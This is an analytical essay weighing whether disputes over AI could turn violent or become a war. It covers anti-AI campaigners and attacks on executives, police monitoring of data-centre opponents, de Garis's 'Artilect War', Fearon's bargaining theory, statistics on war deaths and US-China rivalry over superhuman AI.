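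Stop AI went further in November 2025 by reporting one of its own founders before he had attacked any company. This is better evidence of a commitment to non-violence than a press statement, since the group lost a leader and suffered a good deal of embarrassment.

Critics can still argue that these groups' warnings lead to violence, whatever the groups say in their statements. If a campaigner tells people that a handful of companies are about to kill everyone, a few listeners may conclude that killing an executive is self-defence. Ward said her client had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" to deal with the danger, so he seems to have accepted the campaigners' argument about AI before he rejected their methods.

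The same objection applies to the companies. Abrams points to Altman's Senate testimony that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". If the danger is real, however, people need to hear about it so they can try to prevent it by lawful means. A reasonable standard would distinguish describing a danger from telling people to hurt someone.

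Campaigners also have a practical reason to reject violence. Killing one executive would not stop his company or its competitors abroad. Most campaign groups want an international agreement, which would be much harder to reach if governments saw them as terrorists. De Garis's Terrans reason differently because they think they can win by force, which today's groups have no prospect of doing.

### Should the police watch data-centre opponents?

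Abrams cites reports that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible national security threat. The authorities have some serious reasons for doing so. Someone shot at a councilman's house over a data centre, apparently without warning, and the next attack could kill someone. The Justice Department has argued that Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security work, and Abrams accepts that this may be true, because the government now uses AI in military operations and cybersecurity. After the attack on Altman, the FBI promised not to tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders" or the companies that drive the economy.

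Opponents of monitoring reply that almost everyone it covers is acting lawfully. Many of Gibson's constituents spoke against the project, and only one person fired at his home. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people actively oppose data centres and five of them would attack someone. A screening programme that identified all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 people. The police would be investigating roughly 2,000 innocent people for each attacker, and real screening would be far less accurate.

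Monitoring could also cause some of the violence it is meant to prevent. Lubrano and other researchers warn in tportal's report that watching or suppressing peaceful movements may push some of their members towards radical groups. For example, a farmer who learns that the police have a file on her for speaking at a zoning meeting would have less reason to trust such meetings. Lubrano does not think governments have started well, but he thinks they still have time to avoid the mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism.

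Abrams advises the police to look only for signs of violent intent, and politicians to respond to the public's complaints about AI. The Altman case supports the first part of her advice. The police would have learned very little from Moreno-Gama's membership of a forum for people who fear AI, since its other members shared that fear, but a post about killing executives was a good reason to look at him more closely. The Indianapolis case supports neither side yet. The police had still not identified the attacker, so nobody can say whether monitoring would have found that person.

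The second part of her advice would probably address some motives for violence better than others. In June she noted that 14 states were considering moratoriums on data centres, and thought such measures might ease some of the tension. They might well satisfy people who are angry about water or electricity bills, but not people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. If she is right, attacks over data centres should become rarer in the many places that voted for limits in November.

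### Violence by supporters of AI

None of the eight cases is an attack by supporters of AI on people who oppose it. Moreno-Gama's alleged list named executives and investors, and there is no known list of campaigners. The violence so far has been one-sided, unlike the war de Garis forecast.

This shouldn't count heavily against de Garis, because the Terrans also attack first in his 2008 sequence. Supporters of AI also have little need for violence at present. Their opponents need something to change, while companies can keep building unless someone stops them, and can call the police if someone attacks them. A better test would come if governments shut down leading AI companies by law. Committed Cosmists might then take up arms, as de Garis expects, while people who build AI mainly for money would be more likely to challenge the shutdown in court.

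So far, AI companies are paying for protection, which is nothing like raising an army. Tportal reports that they have hired specialists in intelligence and counter-terrorism to assess threats, and that SpaceX paid $4 million in one year to the firm that guards Musk, twice as much as two years before. Bodyguards are an ordinary expense for a famous billionaire who receives threats, and Musk would need them even if he had never founded an AI company.

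## Whether such a division could become a war

The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco hurt nobody, and neither side in the dispute over AI has an army. De Garis has two arguments for expecting the dispute to become a war that kills billions. The first is that the Terrans must attack before artilects exist, because afterwards they would be too weak to win. The second is that great wars have become deadlier since Napoleon's time, so one late in this century should kill billions. The first argument is about why the war would start and the second is about how large it would be, so either could be wrong even if the other is right.

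### Why the Terrans would not wait

War destroys lives and property that both sides could have kept, so some bargain should suit both of them better than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why states with sensible leaders still fail to reach such a bargain. The first is private information, since each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and can gain by bluffing about them. The second is a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

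De Garis's first strike is a commitment problem, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year. Each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so owning the territory forever is worth 10 units. State B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance from next year, when state A will be stronger. Each side would lose 1 unit of value by fighting.

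- If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
- If B waits, the most that A can give it this year is the whole territory, worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, so A will offer no more than that, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is worth 1.9.

B therefore attacks. Yet a permanent deal that gave B 65% of the territory would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, and A can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a war. Both sides would prefer the deal, but nobody can make A keep it. In general, Fearon shows that B attacks when

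δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, C is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight B gives to next year (0.9 in the example). A fast enough loss of power can outweigh a fairly high cost of war.

In Fearon's model, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. The Terrans have more to fear than a bad peace, and a promise would reassure them even less, because Cosmists cannot promise anything on behalf of machines that redesign themselves. Annas and colleagues imagined unaltered humans killing altered ones preemptively, and those unaltered humans face much the same problem.

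De Garis's reasoning is respectable and has some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

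Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind all the commitment problems that Fearon describes. Artilects would certainly be a large shift, but speed is a difficulty for de Garis. The war he predicts depends on slow progress, which gives the Terrans time to arm but weakens their reason to attack in any particular year, because their odds will be only slightly worse the next year.

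Fearon also describes how the side that is growing stronger can avoid being attacked by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over. European states did this when they let a rival take territory to balance their own gains. An AI company could let foreign inspectors into its data centres and give them the power to shut the centres down. A company that wants profits might accept this, but a Cosmist could not, because the new strength is what he wants to create. The argument for a first strike is therefore much stronger against Cosmists than against the people building AI now, few of whom seem to be Cosmists.

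De Garis's Cosmists arm themselves too, which creates a second danger. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. For states, he shows that no peace can hold by itself if the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined harm war would do to both sides. Suppose one side wins 90% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if the other does. Peace then collapses only if the combined harm would be less than 60% of the value of what they are fighting over. A war that killed half of humanity would do nearly everyone more harm than that.

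Fearon doubts that leaders often reason like the gunslingers. Even the leaders of July 1914, many of whom believed in striking first, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage of striking first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

### How many lives a first strike would have to save

De Garis's Terrans would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. In the 2001 draft, de Garis compares this with Stalin, who accepted about 100,000 dead and injured soldiers for each major city his army took on the way to Berlin. The comparison leaves out probability, since Hitler's army was certainly killing people and artilects might never harm anyone.

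The following arithmetic is not de Garis's, and its inputs are illustrative. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, a strike costs D lives, and waiting adds a probability q that artilects kill everyone. Assume for now that the strike removes this added risk completely. It then saves lives on average if

q × 8 billion > D.

| What the strike leads to | Average deaths from the strike | Added chance of extinction that would justify it |
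|---|---|---|
| A purge and no war | 8 million | 0.1% |
| A purge, with a 10% chance that it becomes a war that kills 4 billion | About 407 million | 5.1% |
| A war that kills 4 billion | 4 billion | 50% |

Among AI researchers who have estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% or 10%. On this reckoning, a Terran who accepted that range, and thought that waiting would add all of that risk, could easily justify a clean purge but could not come close to justifying a war that kills 4 billion people. De Garis's two arguments therefore conflict, because the more deaths the Terrans foresee, the less reason they have to strike. He partly noticed this in 2001, when he called it a "tragic conclusion" that humanity would nearly kill itself off to avoid the risk of artilects doing so.

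The strike might also fail to remove the risk. If it removes only a fraction r of it, the threshold becomes

q > D / (r × 8 billion + (1 − r) × D).

If a war kills 4 billion people and removes half the risk, q must exceed 67%. In the 2001 scenario, later generations of Cosmists keep trying until they succeed, so a Terran victory removes almost none of the risk in the long run and the threshold approaches 100%. Victory would still delay the machines, which would have some value if people used the time to make them safer.

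Counting future generations greatly lowers the threshold. If 100 people will be born for each person now alive if humanity survives, extinction would mean the loss of 808 billion lives, and the threshold for a war that kills 4 billion people falls from 50% to about 0.5%. But a war that large might also end humanity, and a 1% chance of that would raise the threshold to about 1.5%. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction from AI, and nearly as strong a reason to avoid starting a war that could cause it.

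Few people decide whether to kill by working out averages, and many think that killing innocent people is wrong even if it would save more. Mistakes are probably the greater danger. The Terrans in the 2008 paper plan to kill millions, not billions. A Terran leader who underestimated the Cosmists' weapons could expect the war in the table's first row but start the one in the third. Both of Fearon's explanations would then apply, because the commitment problem gives the Terrans a reason to strike and private information can keep them from knowing how many people would die.

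### The line from Napoleon to the artilects

De Garis supports his death toll with a graph. In the 2008 version, de Garis plots 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and billions for the Artilect War. He gives no equation, but it is easy to supply one. Taking 75 million for the Second World War, deaths grew 75 times in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. This is about 3.4% a year, or a doubling every 21 years. Another 145 years at the same rate gives

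75 million × 75^(145/130) ≈ 9 billion

deaths in a great war in 2090. That is more people than are alive today, though perhaps not more than will be alive then.

The answer depends heavily on small choices:

| Starting and ending points | Deaths in 2090 |
|---|---|
| 1 million in 1815, 75 million in 1945 | 9 billion |
| The same, with 50 million in 1945 | 4 billion |
| The same, with 100 million in 1945 | 17 billion |
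| 5 million in 1815, 75 million in 1945 | 1.5 billion |
| 20 million in 1918, 75 million in 1945 | 90 billion |

The fourth row matters because historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic wars killed several million people, including civilians, rather than one million. The last row uses two of de Garis's own points and gives a predicted death toll of about ten times the current world population.

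The choice of wars is a more basic problem. China's Taiping Rebellion, which ended in 1864, probably killed at least 20 million people, but the first line in the table gives only about 5 million for that year. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists much older wars, although the estimates are very uncertain. By its figures, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms in the third century killed about 38 million people, more than twice as many as the First World War. That was about 19% of the world's population, the largest share for any conflict in the paper. A line through these wars would not rise steadily towards the present.

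The line also does not fit wars after 1945. It gives about 1.1 billion deaths for 2026, but no war since the Second World War has killed even a tenth as many people as that war did.

De Garis's better argument, which does not need the graph, is that weapons late in this century will be able to kill billions. He is probably right about the weapons, but their power only sets an upper limit on how many people a war would kill.

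### Wars without a typical size

Research on the sizes of wars gives a reason to distrust any such line. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their sizes fit a power law, a pattern in which most cases are small, a few are enormous, and none is typical. In his illustration, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. For the larger wars, his estimate implies that a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

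A new war began about every two years throughout the period, and Clauset found no clear change in how often wars began or how large they were. He also simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed. About 11% of them contained a run of large wars as dense as the one from 1914 to 1939, and 62% contained a calm like the one after 1940. Chance could therefore explain both de Garis's rising line and the relative peace that followed.

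Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war as large as the Second World War. Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) found no sign that wars had become less deadly. The evidence is not settled, and statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions from the same data. Clauset estimates that the calm since the Second World War would have to last about another century before statistics alone could show that the pattern of war had changed.

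Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar result with 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They found no trend in the last 500 years, for which the records are better. Wars that killed at least 50 million people were about 345 years apart on average, but the gaps varied too much for that average to be of much use for prediction. They also argue that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger. When a few huge wars account for most of the deaths, the historical record probably lacks the worst wars that could happen. They corrected for this by fitting a curve to the death tolls of large wars and capping it at the world's population, which gave an average for large conflicts about twice the recorded one.

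These findings give De Garis some support, because they allow for a future war larger than any so far, including one that kills billions. But neither study supports his claim that such a war is due.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) estimates how long it would take for a war with a billion battle deaths to occur if the pattern of the last two centuries continued. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives his median estimate as 1,339 years, with a range from about 400 to 11,000. Clauset told the magazine that nobody should treat such figures as predictions.

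The figure also leaves out civilians, whom de Garis counts. About 17 million of the 75 million people killed in the Second World War died in battle. At that ratio, a war with a billion total deaths would have about 220 million battle deaths. If Clauset's pattern held, a war that large would occur roughly every 600 years, which gives about a one-in-ten chance of one before 2100. This rough calculation extends the pattern far beyond any recorded war, and it covers wars fought for any reason. It still suggests that the chance of gigadeath this century is far too high to ignore, but far below the near certainty in the first chapter of de Garis's 2001 draft.

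### What a civil war needs

Bitter disagreement rarely leads to civil war. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), by James Fearon and David Laitin, examined 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. It found that ethnically or religiously divided countries were no more likely to have a civil war than others with the same income. Poverty, political instability, large populations and mountainous terrain mattered more. A country with $1,000 less income per person had about 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Fearon and Laitin argue that nearly every country has angry people, but small bands of rebels survive only where the state is too weak to find them.

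Other researchers, including Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, put more weight on grievances, particularly those of ethnic groups shut out of power. Neither explanation makes a civil war over AI look likely in the United States, which is a rich country with a powerful army and police. Opponents of AI are not shut out of power either, since they won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres in November.

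Three older disputes show how much difference organisation and territory make:

| Dispute | Who used force | Territory they held | What they faced | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites in England, 1811–16 | Bands of textile workers | None | About 12,000 soldiers | A mill owner murdered, 17 men hanged at York in January 1813 |
| Abortion in the United States since 1977 | Individuals and very small groups | None | Police and federal courts | 11 murders, 42 bombings and about 200 arsons, by the National Abortion Federation's count |
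| Slavery in the United States up to 1861 | State militias, then a Confederate army | Eleven states | A federal army of about 16,000 | About 700,000 deaths in the war that followed |

The Luddites most closely resemble the factory arsonists in de Garis's 2008 sequence. The Luddites had a real grievance, because employers were using machines to cut their wages, and many of their neighbours protected them. But they had no town or county of their own to defend, and troops and executions ended most of the machine-breaking within a few years.

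Abortion is a better test of whether beliefs about mass death lead to war. Millions of Americans believe that each abortion kills a person, and therefore that about a million people die this way in the United States every year. To them, these deaths are certain and happening now, rather than a 5% or 10% chance of deaths later. Yet nearly all of them have voted, marched, prayed or gone to court. Opponents of abortion have committed 11 murders since 1977, all of them between 1993 and 2015. A first strike therefore needs more than a large number of people who accept the arithmetic. Terrans who thought they had two years left might behave differently, though, because opponents of abortion had decades to win by lawful means, and in 2022 the Supreme Court gave them much of what they wanted.

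American slaveholders held about 4 million people, whom they valued at roughly $3 billion. Militias fought over slavery in Kansas in the 1850s, but they probably killed fewer than a hundred people for political reasons. Full-scale war began only after state governments left the Union, taking their taxes, militias and land with them.

Secession was also partly a commitment problem. Abraham Lincoln promised not to interfere with slavery where it existed, and in March 1861 Congress passed a constitutional amendment to guarantee this, but too few states ratified it. Seven states had already seceded because their leaders expected the free states to keep growing until they could break any promise, and wanted to act while they still had a chance of winning. Of the three disputes, this one most resembles de Garis's first strike, and it had governments on both sides.

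A civil war over AI would probably need something similar. A governor might send the National Guard to close a data centre that the federal government considered vital to national security. Even that would not necessarily lead to war. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent about a thousand paratroopers, and the standoff ended without any deaths.

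If a civil war started, it would probably be much smaller than de Garis expects. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, simulated civil wars in several large countries. They first drew a death toll for the opening year, scaled to the country's population. For example, the Kurdish insurgency in Turkey killed 442 people in 1984, about 9 per million inhabitants, which would be about 3,200 people in the United States. They then multiplied each year's deaths by a factor drawn from past wars. In a typical year of war, the fighting has a 10% risk of becoming about twice as deadly and a 1% risk of becoming at least ten times as deadly.

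In a model of a hypothetical American civil war beginning in 2025, the most common result was about 10,000 battle deaths, and most results fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The model does not estimate how likely such a war is.

Clauset and colleagues also found that very large civil wars tend to become less intense, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits and money. Wars between states show no such tendency, since governments can tax, conscript and bring in allies. A war over AI that killed billions would therefore almost certainly be a war between states.

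### Governments as the camps

De Garis expected rivalry between the United States and China to drive both countries to build ever more intelligent machines, and in 2008 he predicted that China would become the stronger of the two. Much of this looks right, but if so, both governments are on the builders' side. A war between them over AI would be about who builds artilects first rather than whether to build them, and it could happen even if their citizens were neither Cosmists nor Terrans.

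Fearon's argument fits a war between states over advanced AI better than the war de Garis describes, because states already have armies. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first country to build superhuman AI might gain such an advantage, through rapid growth, new weapons or a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, that nobody could ever hold it to a promise again. The post considers this advantage more likely than not if one country builds superhuman AI alone. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to attack first, even if the leading country sincerely meant to share the benefits.

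Private information makes the problem worse. Satellite images can show tanks and data centres, but not which programs the data centres are running. A government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival had nearly finished building an advanced AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and secret interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each government would know this and hold back. The proposal also includes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

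De Garis's Terrans strike first by killing the people who build advanced AI. But today's most advanced AI depends on enormous buildings full of scarce chips, and sabotaging those might kill hardly anyone. Almost all the expected deaths would then come from the chance that the sabotage starts a war. With a 1% chance of a war that kills 4 billion people, the expected toll is 40 million deaths, so the sabotage saves lives on average if waiting adds more than a 0.5% chance of human extinction. A government could much more easily conclude that this sabotage is justified than that killing the builders is.

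This kind of deterrence has weaknesses. A nuclear test is visible, but AI improves a little at a time, so rivals may disagree about when anyone has passed the threshold. An attack may also only delay a rival. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq did not go to war over it but continued its nuclear programme in secret and on a larger scale. A country that lost a data centre might similarly build several smaller ones underground.

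The LessWrong post recommends more openness and better ways for states to commit themselves. Openness could backfire if a country learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought. To help states commit, the post suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. A rival would still have to check that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could train it away later.

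The two governments have taken only modest steps so far. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue. The incident channel addresses the problem of private information. If one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks by accident, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel does not address the commitment problem, because neither side has agreed to limit what it builds.

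Trump has shown no wish to slow AI development. According to CBS News, he said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and AP reported that on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. De Garis expected a government in such a rivalry to behave much like this. But the rivals are talking to each other before either has superhuman machines, and de Garis made little allowance for that. The two governments could use these talks to negotiate limits if they came to fear the machines more than each other.

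A true Artilect War between states would require at least one powerful government to become Terran and demand that others stop building superhuman AI, which none has done. If the United States banned superhuman AI after a serious accident and China did not, or the other way round, the government that stopped would face exactly the problem Fearon described. It would grow weaker each year while its rival approached something the first government believed could kill everyone. It could offer its rival concessions in return for stopping, sabotage its rival's data centres, or start building again itself. Building again seems the most likely, because it needs neither an agreement nor an attack. Both governments would then be building superhuman AI, which would put them back on the same side of de Garis's question.

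### The numbers forecasters have given

Hardly anyone has put a probability on a war over AI. Caviola called a civil war over AI rights very unlikely but gave no figure. The LessWrong post gives a probability only for the advantage that might tempt a state to attack.

The closest careful forecasts cover catastrophes caused by AI or nuclear weapons, not a war over AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, which defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median forecast among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, was a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 and a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would. AI specialists gave 12% for AI, and nuclear specialists gave 8% for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war that began with an attack on a data centre might count under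 either heading, and the published figures include no separate estimate for it.

Another estimate starts from the rough one-in-ten chance of a war that kills a billion people before 2100. Suppose such a war had a one-in-five chance of being mainly about AI, and a war about AI had a one-in-ten chance of being between builders and people who wanted nobody to build it, rather than between two builders. The chance of the war de Garis describes would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. The last two inputs are guesses, and doubling both would raise the result to 0.8%. To justify the near certainty of de Garis's first chapter, there would have to be a reason to think that AI makes great wars far more common than they have been for two centuries, and his graph does not provide one.
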